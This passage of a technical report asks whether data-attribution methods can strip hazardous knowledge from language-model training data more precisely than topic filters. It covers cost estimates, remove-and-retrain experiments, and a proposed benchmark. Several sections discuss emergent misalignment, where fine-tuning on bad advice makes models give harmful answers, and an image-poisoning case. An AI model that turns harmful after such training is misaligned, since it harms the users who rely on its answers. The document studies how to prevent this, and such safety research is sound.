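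In later experiments, models made more inferences of this kind, but mostly about how they should behave. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites one in which models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act as though it lived in that century. These results show that models learn more than their training examples state, but inferring a habit from consistent examples is much easier than inferring a laboratory method from scattered remarks.

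### Finding the pieces

An example from cooking shows why scattered knowledge is hard to trace. Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from knowing that jelly made with fresh pineapple doesn't set, and uses a tracer to find and delete every page that says so. One remaining page, about enzymes, says that fresh pineapple contains a substance that breaks down proteins. Another, about desserts, says that jelly sets because of gelatin, which is a protein. Anyone who knows both facts can work out that fresh pineapple will keep jelly from setting.

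A tracer that checks for entailment would read the two pages separately and correctly conclude that neither states the fact. BM25 might rank both fairly high because one contains "pineapple" and the other "jelly", but thousands of pages that have nothing to do with setting also contain one of those words. An influence score could in principle pick out the right two. But if the effect is spread over thousands of documents, as with the distances to City 50337, each one has only a small share of it. If there are many pages about pineapple enzymes, saturation could also bring the score for each one close to zero.

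A developer could instead write queries for the information from which a model could infer the fact, as well as for the fact itself. The developer would have to know every way a model might infer it, and deleting every page about gelatin would also remove a lot of harmless material on chemistry and cooking.

A subject filter removes the pieces of a fact if they fall within its subject. A food science filter would probably delete both pages, even if its designers had never considered pineapple. A dessert filter would delete only one, and the model could still learn from a chemistry textbook that gelatin is a protein. Hints about City 50337 could appear in airline timetables, shipping records and a pilot's memoirs, which no single subject covers.

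### Whether to remove the whole subject

The main argument for removing whole subjects is that a model that knows most of a field may be able to reconstruct a missing fact from the facts around it. The argument gets stronger as models improve. Treutlein and colleagues allowed no step-by-step reasoning, but current models routinely reason at length before answering, and they can combine facts they learned separately. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least monitor this reasoning, as long as the written steps reflect what the model is doing, but nobody can once the model is openly available.

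Some facts can't be deduced from related knowledge. People learned them through years of experiments, often after several plausible answers turned out to be wrong. For example, a model that understands yeast and gluten perfectly still can't deduce how long dough made from a particular flour takes to rise on a particular day. If hazardous knowledge consists largely of such details, removing the documents that state them might be enough, and the developer could keep the rest of the field in the training data.

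This reply holds only if the experimental results are gone too. The models worked out the location of City 50337 from measurements, though nobody could have deduced it by reasoning alone. If a corpus still contains a few hundred bakers' notes on failed and successful loaves, a model might infer the rising time from them, even though none of them states the general rule. A subject filter would probably delete the notes along with the textbooks, but a tracer might keep them because each one describes only one loaf.

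The experiments by Shilov and colleagues and by Maiwald and colleagues give some support to narrower removal, because much broader filters suppressed the unwanted knowledge only somewhat more. But even the narrower filters covered a whole subject or a natural family of proteins. Neither team removed individual facts while keeping related ones, so the results can't show how easily a model would fill in the missing facts.

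### Whether precise knowledge comes from few documents

Two teams had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful replies. To explain why filtering biology had worked so much better, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without knowing anything in particular, but they suspect that scientific knowledge is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents". If they are right, this would help the case for tracing.

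They suspect this but did not test it. Their blocklist removed about 35 million pretraining documents, so their results show at most that a lot of the unwanted knowledge came from those documents. To find out whether a few thousand of them were responsible, they would have had to remove only those and leave the rest of the biology in the corpus.

The counts by Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the documents relevant to a fact make up a small share of the corpus, as the hypothesis holds, but can still be numerous. Most of their trivia questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Even 100,000 is a tiny share of a corpus of several hundred million, but a tracer has to find nearly all of them, and finding 99,000 would still leave 1,000. Tracing works well only if each fact appears in a few dozen documents at most, and O'Brien and colleagues make a weaker claim than that.

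In a failed experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to contain false information, subtly in one version and in another so heavily that school-level cell biology kept appearing in the text. They mixed these documents into the final phase of training, expecting the models to learn wrong answers, but the filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous-biology questions than before.

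O'Brien and colleagues think the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the test. If so, the higher scores did not reflect real knowledge, and the result does not refute the hypothesis. The subtle version may also have left some true statements intact, which would have taught the models real answers. In either case, documents written to mislead a model about a subject improved its scores on that subject. A tracer that deleted only the true statements of each fact could therefore leave text that still helps the model choose the right answer.

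## What attribution costs across a whole corpus

A tracer has to find nearly every document that conveys a fact, so it has to search the whole corpus. BM25 can do this with little computation, but gradient-based methods need far more because they run a language model over every document.

### Computing the gradients

To score a document by its gradient, the developer runs the model forward over the text to get its predictions, then backward to find how each parameter affected the loss. Training takes the same two steps and then adjusts the parameters, which adds little. The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass about four. For a model with $P$ parameters and a corpus of $D$ tokens, the total is

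$$C \approx 6PD$$

Scoring a corpus once therefore takes about as much computation as training on it once. Chang and colleagues trained their largest model on C4 twice, so by this formula, scoring C4 took about half as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Scoring every document by gradient would have taken about 2.26 × 10²² operations, about 86 times the 2.62 × 10²⁰ used to build and run their most expensive topic filter. The ratio rises to 120 if gradient scoring is as inefficient as their training, which used 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, mainly because it repeated some calculations to save memory.

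About half of the filter's compute went to generating extra training documents for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. Running the finished classifier took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and gradient scoring would take nearly 300 times as many. The gap widens as models grow, because gradient scoring would take ten times as much compute for a model ten times the size trained on the same text, while the filter's compute would stay the same.

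The gap is much smaller in chip-hours, though. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is 18% of the 15,632 chip-hours that training took, so the chips must have been working far below their capacity during filtering. If gradient scoring ran as efficiently as training, it would take about 11,300 chip-hours, four times as many as the filter. A developer could probably make the filter much faster, but nobody has shown an 86-fold saving in practice.

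Better software also makes gradient scoring faster. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution library that is on average 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor. The library can handle a model with 110 billion parameters on four chips, but each speed test scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A method that uses the full model's gradients still needs the forward and backward passes, whatever software runs it.

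A developer could save more computation by collecting the gradients during training, which computes them anyway. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents another attribution library, estimates that this adds 17% to the running time. But a gradient from early in training comes from a model that has learned very little, so it may be a poor guide to how the document affects the finished model. The developer would also have to store the gradients.

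### Storing the gradients

TrackStar reduces the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers of four bytes each. For the 365 million passages in C4, the index takes up

$$365{,}000{,}000 \times 65{,}536 \times 4 \approx 9.57 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

The index takes up 96 terabytes, or 87 if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes, which is the figure Chang and colleagues report. At roughly four bytes per token, the text of C4 takes up 0.64 terabytes, so the index is about 150 times as large.

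C4 has only 160 billion tokens, and developers now train models on trillions. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, divided into passages of the same average length, the index would take up about 6,000 terabytes.

Searching an index of this size would also be slow. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues found that loading stored gradients took about 96% of the search time for one earlier method. With a seven-billion-parameter model, that method took 13 minutes to search 1.8 terabytes for 1,000 queries. At the same speed, searching 6 petabytes would take about a month, although a developer could divide the work among many machines.

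LoRIF shrinks the index by approximating each layer's compressed gradient, which is a grid of numbers, as one column multiplied by one row. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same technique to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. On the seven-billion-parameter model, LoRIF used a twentieth of the earlier method's storage, and its tail-patch gain was 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.55. The same saving would reduce the 6 petabytes to about 300 terabytes, which a large developer could store. But the developer would still have to compute every gradient once, and Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on large models only with fine-tuning data.

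A developer can avoid the index by choosing the queries in advance, running the corpus through the model, and keeping each document's scores while discarding its gradient. Quirke and colleagues include this on-the-fly scoring in their library. Scoring this way needs no lossy compression, and the scores for one query over ten trillion tokens would take up only about 90 gigabytes. But if an expert thinks of another dangerous fact a month later, the developer has to run the whole corpus through the model again. With an index, the developer would only have to compute the new query's gradient and search.

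### Tracing after training

Gradient-based methods need a trained model, so the developer has to train one, score the corpus, delete documents and train a new model on what remains. The first model retains what it learned from the deleted documents, so the developer must also keep it secure. That model doesn't necessarily have to get a fact right for attribution to work. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar did about as well on facts their model got wrong (mean reciprocal rank 0.379) as on facts it got right (0.358).

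The two training runs and the scoring take about 2.7 times the computation of a single training run, based on operation counts from O'Brien and colleagues. If the second model can still reproduce the fact because the tracer missed some restatements, another round of scoring and training adds the computation of another 1.7 training runs.

A company that regularly trains new models could score its next corpus with its current model. This would avoid the extra training run, but the company would still have to score the corpus.

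BM25 and embedding search avoid both the extra training run and the gradient scoring. Embedding search also needs a much smaller index than TrackStar. Gecko turns each passage into 768 numbers, which take up about 1.1 terabytes for C4. In the tests on C4, both methods were also better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, so a developer who wants to delete those passages would use more computation with TrackStar and get worse results.

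All of these methods need a written list of facts. Chang and colleagues got theirs easily, by taking 1.2 million facts from a public dataset built from Wikipedia. They wrote one template for each of 97 kinds of relation, such as the country where something is located, and filled in the names automatically. A developer worried about hazardous knowledge would need specialists to write the list and strict security to protect it.

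WMDP cost over $200,000, or about $55 per question, which is a rough guide to the expense of writing the list. At that price, a list ten times as long would cost about $2 million, while O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on computing for all their pretraining runs. The list would be a smaller share of the budget for a company training a much larger model.

### More accurate methods

TrackStar compresses gradients, which saves computation and storage but makes its scores less accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned 400 versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on different parts of a set of Wikipedia text, then tested how well TrackStar and three other methods predicted the results. Each method predicts the effect of leaving out a set of documents by adding up their individual scores. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, averaged over 50 queries.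 A perfect method would score 1 and a useless one around 0.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients from the finished model | 0.184 |
| EK-FAC | Full gradients from the finished model and a closer approximation to the Hessian | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | Gradients and Hessians from several stages of training | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | Exact calculation through the whole training run | 0.983 |

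EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable by treating each layer separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part by combining two matrices with about 34 million entries in total, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs.

SOURCE accounts for how a document's effect depends on what the model had already learned before training on it. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. If it computes fresh gradients for each segment, the computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of segments. The method also needs copies of the model saved during training.

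MAGIC calculates how the loss on a query would change if each document had counted slightly more or less in training. It saves the state of the model at intervals, then works backward from the query through every training update. Each backward calculation starts from one query, or from the average of several, so tracing 100 facts separately would take 100 calculations, each probably using at least as much compute as training the model.

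Quirke and colleagues suggest using MAGIC's approach to filter biosecurity knowledge, because this filtering requires very high accuracy. They have used the approach on a model with seven billion parameters, but only for a fine-tuning run of 130 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used over 4,000 times as many tokens in the pretraining and final phases of their models together.

TrackStar scored low partly because its users chose to store so little. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, in which TrackStar scored 0.262 with about 617 gigabytes of stored gradients and 0.134 with 39 gigabytes. EK-FAC scored 0.394 and stored about 2 gigabytes, but it had to recompute the gradients for each batch of queries. That took 20 hours for 487 queries, compared with four minutes for the larger version of TrackStar.

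A method with a low correlation may still be useful for deletion, which depends mainly on the highest-ranked documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a fine-tuning experiment that compared EK-FAC with TracIn, a simpler gradient-based method. Deleting the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest made the retrained model significantly worse at predicting the test text than deleting those that TracIn ranked highest.

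A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a method can remove a fact, either. All four methods estimate the effect of removing one document, and the test relies on these effects adding up. When many documents state the same fact, the effects may not add up because of saturation, and even MAGIC could correctly score each document near zero. A test that leaves out random parts of the training data is unlikely to expose this problem, because it will rarely leave out every statement of a fact.

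### Ways to reduce the cost

Gradient scoring takes compute in proportion to the size of the model, so a developer could use a smaller model for scoring. To match the total compute of the O'Brien filter, the scoring model could have at most about 80 million parameters. The smallest model that Chang and colleagues trained had 154 million. It answered 16% of their fact questions correctly, compared with 32% for the largest, and TrackStar was worse at finding passages that state a fact when it used the smaller models. A developer who uses a small model loses some accuracy and learns what influenced that model rather than the one they want to make safe.

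Another option is to score only the documents that a blocklist flags. The list from O'Brien and colleagues flagged about 9% of the documents. If these documents were of average length, scoring them with the full model would take about 6% of the computation used for training, seven times as much as the complete filter takes. With a billion-parameter scoring model, the share would fall to about 0.9%, close to the filter's 0.83%.

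This approach gives up one of tracing's main advantages, because the tracer never runs on the documents that the blocklist missed. With a blocklist for American colleges, the cyclist's post about Carleton would stay in the corpus however accurate the tracer was. The tracer's only use would be to return harmless documents to the corpus. That would still be valuable, since most of the documents flagged by the biology blocklist were probably harmless, but the classifier in the O'Brien filter already does this, and tracing would have to do it better to justify the extra work.

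Grosse and colleagues made a similar compromise. They used word matching to choose 10,000 passages for each query and calculated influence only for those. They warn that this misses some of the most interesting cases, in which a model learns from text that shares few words with the query. The saving also shrinks as the list of facts grows. If 10,000 facts had no candidate passages in common, the developer would have to score 100 million passages, more than a quarter of C4.

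A developer could also calculate gradients for a small sample and train a much smaller model to predict the scores. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) proposed models of data influence in *MATES*, though their aim was to make pretraining more efficient rather than safer. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a text encoder with 68 million parameters to reproduce the influence rankings of a model with four billion. The encoder turns each document into a short list of numbers, and comparing two lists gives an estimate of influence. The encoder was 35 times as fast as computing gradients on the larger model. After training on 300 examples, it reproduced the larger model's rankings better than gradients from models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did.

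Running such an encoder over the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost exactly as many as their classifier took. This largely solves the computing problem, as long as the encoder's scores are good enough.

On a small test of fact tracing, an encoder trained on influence scores did nearly as well as the best gradient-based method. The task was to search a pool of 5,473 training examples for those that expressed each of 66 facts. The encoder's recall@50 was 0.460, compared with 0.499 for the best gradient-based method and 0.349 for BM25. Before training on influence scores, the same encoder scored 0.279. It took about eight minutes, including the initial training, while the best gradient-based method took 43.

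Kachler and colleagues report that the encoder performs significantly worse on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. A pretraining corpus is far more varied than their test data, and an encoder trained on influence scores for one kind of hazardous fact might miss the documents behind another. The developer might then need new gradient scores and another round of training for each kind. The encoder also reproduces any errors in the scores it was trained on, including low scores caused by saturation.

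## Experiments that remove traced data and retrain

In a remove-and-retrain test of an attribution method, researchers delete the training data that the method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure what it has lost. To decide between tracing and topic filtering, such a test would have to remove unwanted facts from a pretraining corpus and compare the result with that of a topic classifier given the same task. The closest experiments each lack some part of this comparison.

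The closest experiment on facts is by Yu and colleagues, who tried to remove 50 facts from a small model's fine-tuning data. But the facts were harmless, and the baseline was BM25 rather than a topic filter.

### Biosecurity knowledge in a filtered model

The experiment by Quirke and colleagues is the closest to this report's subject. They started with one of the seven-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered text, so it had little knowledge of dangerous biology. They then added some by fine-tuning it on 130 million tokens. About 85% of this text came from the papers released with WMDP, and the rest came from the mix that O'Brien and colleagues had used in their final training phase. They used MAGIC to estimate how much each token had helped the model answer the WMDP biology questions that are hard to answer correctly by guessing.

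To check the estimates, the team fine-tuned the model again without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential and, for comparison, without a random 10%. Removing the influential tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from removing random ones. MAGIC had clearly found tokens that mattered, even though nearly all the text was about the same subject.

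The effect itself is modest. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, a rise of 0.062 multiplies that probability by

$$e^{-0.062} \approx 0.94$$

A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 40% would give it 37.6% after the traced deletion and 39.9% after the random one. The model could still learn much of the same knowledge from the other 90% of the tokens, most of which came from biology papers.

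Random removal is also a weak baseline. Biology papers are full of common words, punctuation and author names, so many of the randomly removed tokens carry little knowledge of biology. A token classifier like the one Rathi and Radford built would skip most of these too, and it might have done as well as MAGIC with far less computation. A document classifier would have had little basis for choosing among the documents, because most of them were on the subject it filters for. For the same reason, the experiment didn't test the hardest part of tracing, finding a few relevant documents among hundreds of millions.

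The team also appears to have measured the loss on the same questions it used to choose which tokens to delete. A developer would want results for questions that were not used in the tracing, and for harmless biology, since the 13 million deleted tokens probably contained some of that too.

### Attribution against a harm classifier

The experiments that compare attribution with a stronger baseline examine model behaviour. When researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, it often starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, suits attribution research because researchers know which examples are bad and can repeat the fine-tuning with little compute.

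Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jaburi and colleagues (2025) used attribution to find the fine-tuning data behind a model's misaligned answers. Filtering out that data reduced misalignment as much as, and in some cases more than, filtering with WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether chatbot requests and replies are harmful.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, describe what seems to be a later stage of the same project in much more detail, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent evidence. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. One example told a software engineer to master HTML and CSS as the most critical skills for a job running servers. The team then asked the model 44 questions, mostly on other matters, and had a second language model rate the answers. By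 those ratings, about 45% were misaligned.

The researchers tried several ways of choosing 20% of the examples to remove, and retrained 12 times for each. Removing a random 20% hardly changed the result. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered misalignment to about 40%, while removing the 20% it ranked least influential raised misalignment to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

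This task was very hard for WildGuard because every example was harmful and it had classified them all as unsafe. Paulo and colleagues had to rank the examples by WildGuard's confidence, a use it wasn't designed for. They acknowledge this and expect that better harmfulness baselines exist.

Another, fairer test used a mix of half bad advice and half good. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one. EK-FAC scored only 0.9171, but when each method removed its top-ranked 20% of examples, the model trained on the EK-FAC-filtered data was slightly less misaligned. EK-FAC removed fewer bad examples, but those it removed seem to have been more harmful.

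This is the best evidence that attribution can improve on a classifier by ranking examples within an unwanted category. If this held for hazardous knowledge, a developer could delete the virology papers that teach a model most and keep others that a topic filter would remove. But the team couldn't fully explain what made an example influential. Influential examples tended to be more confident and more plainly wrong, but using a language model to select examples by such qualities affected misalignment less than using EK-FAC.

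A drop from 45% to 40% would also be of little use to a developer who wants the behaviour gone. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice (about 295 examples) made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of it. Partial removal has also failed with image classifiers. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Goel and colleagues used manipulated training images to plant an error. Deleting a random half of those images and retraining left the error in place, while deleting all of them removed it.

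### When a language model simply reads the data

Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They had each method pick 6,000 documents to delete, then fine-tuned a model on the rest. The number of deletions matched the number of risky examples, so a perfect method would delete all the risky advice and nothing else.

The researchers compared EK-FAC with three methods that don't calculate gradients. In the first, a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each document against a written description of the behaviour. In the second, a probe trained on artificial examples of good and bad answers scored the model's internal activity on each document. The third, an activation method, compared how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on a document with how it changed that activity on questions that bring out the behaviour.

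| How the researchers chose 6,000 documents | Risky documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points. With 800 answers per model, the standard error on that gap is about 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The judge missed 163 risky documents, but these were mixed with nearly 6,000 ordinary conversations and were too few to produce any misaligned answers.

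The activation method removed fewer risky documents than EK-FAC but cut misalignment to half the level EK-FAC reached. The number of correctly chosen documents was therefore a poor predictor of the effect of deleting them, as Paulo and colleagues had also found, but this time EK-FAC was the less effective method.

The number of examples deleted may explain much of the disagreement. In the mixed test by Paulo and colleagues, deleting 20% of the examples could remove at most 40% of the bad ones, so it mattered which bad ones a method ranked first. If a test deletes as many examples as there are bad ones, no method can do better than one that recognises them all, and the ranking among them is irrelevant. The test by Rosser and Lee is closer to the situation of a developer who wants to remove all hazardous knowledge. The two teams also used EK-FAC differently. Paulo and colleagues measured influence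 on the contrast between a model's good and bad answers, which should cancel out whatever both kinds of answer share.

Two other results favour methods that recognise unwanted text without estimating its influence. *Concept Influence* tested fine-tuning on four mixtures of benign and misaligned data, and ranking examples by their influence on an "evil" direction in the model's activity worked better than using ordinary influence scores. The simplest alternative, a kind of classifier called a vector filter, only measures how strongly a document activates that direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

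The vector filter did well when the bad examples resembled the questions used to test the model. It sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, which can make a model misaligned but contain nothing that looks evil. Influence should help most in cases like this, where the examples that cause a behaviour don't resemble it.

On real data, however, the vector filter did best. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of a public collection of conversations, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on everything raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low, so the safety gain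 was small, but the result gives no reason to spend compute on gradients.

### Behaviour that removal barely changes

In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee tried to remove ordinary chatbot habits and mostly failed. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents from the data its developers use to turn it into an assistant. They traced seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they deleted the 10% or 25% of documents that each method ranked highest and trained again.

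For every behaviour except refusal, removing the traced documents and retraining generally worked no better than deleting documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet after 10% of the data was deleted, the model still said "your feelings are valid" as often as before. Even stripping the bold markers from every document didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

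Part of the explanation is that the model had probably been exposed to these habits before, since OLMo's earlier training included instructions, reasoning and conversations. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, so they suspect that fine-tuning brings out an assistant character the model has already learned. Another possibility is that nearly every document contributes a little to the habits. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which fits the first explanation.

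Refusal, by contrast, didn't increase when the model trained only on coding problems, but it increased again when the researchers added the highest-ranked documents to those problems. The probe and the language-model judge were best at finding the documents to remove, and the probe took much less compute to run.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they tried to change how often models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four models with EK-FAC and deleted the 2.5% that supposedly most encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of those intended. Giving the selected examples extra weight didn't work reliably either.

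Rewriting the same examples worked much better than deleting them, which had achieved little. When the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones saying the model couldn't answer, the models declined more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. EK-FAC had evidently found examples that were useful to change.

A developer could try the same with hazardous documents by replacing a fact with something false or uninformative. O'Brien and colleagues' failed attempt to use false biology papers is a reason for caution, though the two experiments aren't very alike. A model can decline to answer any question, whereas a false fact has to displace a true one that may also appear in other documents.

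### Toxic text in a pretraining corpus

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution with classifiers in models of up to about a billion parameters, trained from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. It targeted toxic language, which is a behaviour rather than a fact, but its training resembles pretraining much more closely than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples does.

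The team used ordinary influence functions, computed with EK-FAC, to find the passages that did most to make a model with 160 million parameters produce toxic text, then deleted them and retrained the model. Deleting up to 10% of the corpus had little effect, reducing toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Many of the highest-ranked passages owed their scores to punctuation and words like "the". The researchers changed the method in several ways:

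1. They subtracted each passage's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that words common to both would largely cancel out.
2. They scored every token separately, because one insult can sit in a long and otherwise harmless passage.
3. They gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, since an isolated high score is often a mistake.
4. They selected one token on either side of each high-scoring token, and stopped when they had selected 2% of the corpus.
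5. During training, they penalised the model for giving the selected tokens a high probability.

The last step goes beyond filtering because it trains the model against the unwanted text. For a model with 410 million parameters, the team also tried ignoring the selected tokens instead of penalizing them, which is loss masking. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

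| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.80 | 47.6% |
| Delete passages containing listed words | 42.4% | 20.61 | 47.1% |
| Delete passages a classifier finds toxic | 33.4% | 20.60 | 46.4% |
| Ignore the traced tokens | 26% | 20.78 | 48% |
| Penalise the traced tokens | 8.5% | 21.88 | 46.2% |

Most of the advantage came from the penalty, which a developer could also apply to tokens chosen by a classifier. The fair comparison is therefore between the third and fourth rows, where tracing still outperforms the classifier by about seven points, with little difference in the other scores. The team used the same classifier to judge the results, which should have favored the classifier's selections.

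Even so, attribution may not explain the result. Coalson and colleagues traced individual tokens but classified whole passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and a passage with one insult might not have scored as toxic enough to delete. A classifier that scored tokens might have caught the same insults. The tracer also started from about 20,000 toxic examples from the same benchmark as the test prompts, and these contained detailed information about what the test would measure.

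The method is also sensitive to its settings. With the chosen settings, the average toxicity of the worst continuation was about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.44 when the team selected no neighbouring tokens, and 0.48 when they selected two on each side. A developer would have to train several models to find settings that work, and might have to repeat the search for another kind of text.

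Larger models also lost more ordinary ability. With the penalty, perplexity in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 18.74 to 22.22, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.9% to 46.4%. The researchers attribute the loss to the small corpus and expect less damage with more training data, but they haven't tested this.

Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one H100 chip. Coalson and colleagues reduced this to 7.5 hours by using the 160-million-parameter model and making some other time-saving changes, and the smaller model's choices worked about as well. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that influence scores generally worked best on the model that had produced them. For career and educational advice, the scores of some pairs of models were negatively correlated. Scores may be more consistent across models for toxic words than for degrees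 of bad advice. Even with the time reduction, Coalson and colleagues say that their method isn't yet practical for commercial models trained on trillions of tokens.

### Why facts may be different

Some of these failures shouldn't carry over to facts. A model can pick up a liberal lean or a habit of using bold text from almost any conversation, and may have it before fine-tuning begins, but coding problems won't teach it that Carleton College is in Minnesota. Once the documents that state or imply a fact are removed, the model has much less material for reconstructing it than it would for a general habit. The contrast between refusal and the other habits in Rosser and Lee's tests fits this explanation, since refusal seems to have come mainly from identifiable documents.

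Some of the successes may not carry over either. In the misalignment tests, at least half of the examples were bad, but only a tiny share of the documents in a pretraining corpus state a particular fact. With its AUC of 0.9171, EK-FAC would rank about 34 million irrelevant documents above an average relevant one in the corpus of 410 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues used. Even WildGuard, with an AUC of 0.9998, would rank 82,000 above it.

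A behaviour also gives attribution a stronger signal than a single fact does. Coalson and colleagues averaged the gradients of thousands of toxic texts, and found that 10,000 queries worked better than 1,000. Nobody can write 10,000 different queries about a single fact, such as where Carleton is. A developer could pool queries about many hazardous facts, as Quirke and colleagues did with the WMDP questions, but the target would then be something like a topic again.

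Nobody knows in advance which features of bad advice make a model misaligned, so an influence score can reveal something that a reader would miss. A known fact is easier to look for, because a language-model judge can check whether a passage states it. A judge or a narrow classifier should therefore work better than gradients for finding documents that teach a fact, except when they teach it without stating it.

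Finally, the tests of behaviour measure how often a model does something, and a developer might be satisfied with a lower rate. With hazardous knowledge, however, halving the chance of a correct answer may give little protection, because a user can ask the same question ten times in different words.

### What a direct comparison would need

To compare the methods directly, researchers could train models from scratch on the same corpus and change only how they choose what to remove. They could use harmless facts, for example by treating the locations of 200 American colleges as the unwanted knowledge and everything else about those colleges, such as their founders and sports teams, as knowledge to keep. They would write tracing queries for 100 of the locations and no queries for the other 100, which would represent dangerous facts that no expert thought to list.

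Five methods would then choose text to remove:

- a topic classifier for American colleges
- a narrower classifier, trained on labelled passages that reveal where a college is
- BM25, with a language model checking whether each result supports the fact
- a gradient-based attribution method
- random choice

The narrow classifier is essential because, without it, a better result for tracing might only show that removing a narrow target does less damage than removing a broad one. BM25 matters because it has usually found more restatements than gradients have, with much less compute. The researchers could also invent a few dozen colleges and add statements about them to the corpus. They would then know exactly which documents to delete, so they could train one version of the model without them and see how well perfect tracing would work.

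Every method would remove the same number of tokens at each of perhaps three budgets, and the methods would either all remove whole documents or all remove single passages. The researchers would replace the deleted text with other text from the same source, so that all the models trained for the same length of time. They would also have to run each method on the replacement text, because it might contain the facts they had removed.

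Removing the same number of tokens doesn't guarantee the same loss of harmless knowledge, because a model learns more from 1,000 tokens about a college's founder than from 1,000 tokens of page menus. The researchers would therefore give every model the same tests of harmless knowledge, both about colleges and in general, and compare how much unwanted knowledge remained in models that had lost the same amount of harmless knowledge. They would ask for the locations in several wordings and without answer options, and include questions that require combining two facts. They would also run a fine-tuning attack to measure how quickly knowledge of the locations returned.

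The second hundred locations would probably be the most informative. If tracing removed the first hundred and left the second intact, the developer would be protected only against the facts on the list. The topic classifier might remove both sets, along with the facts about founders and sports teams. The developer could then see how much harmless knowledge the model loses in exchange for the wider protection.

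Such an experiment needn't take much computation. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Five methods at three budgets, with three repeats of each, would make 45 runs. Three unfiltered models and three without the planted statements would bring the total to 51. By the same formula, all 51 runs would take roughly a quarter of the computation needed to train one of the models in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, not counting the scoring of the corpus.

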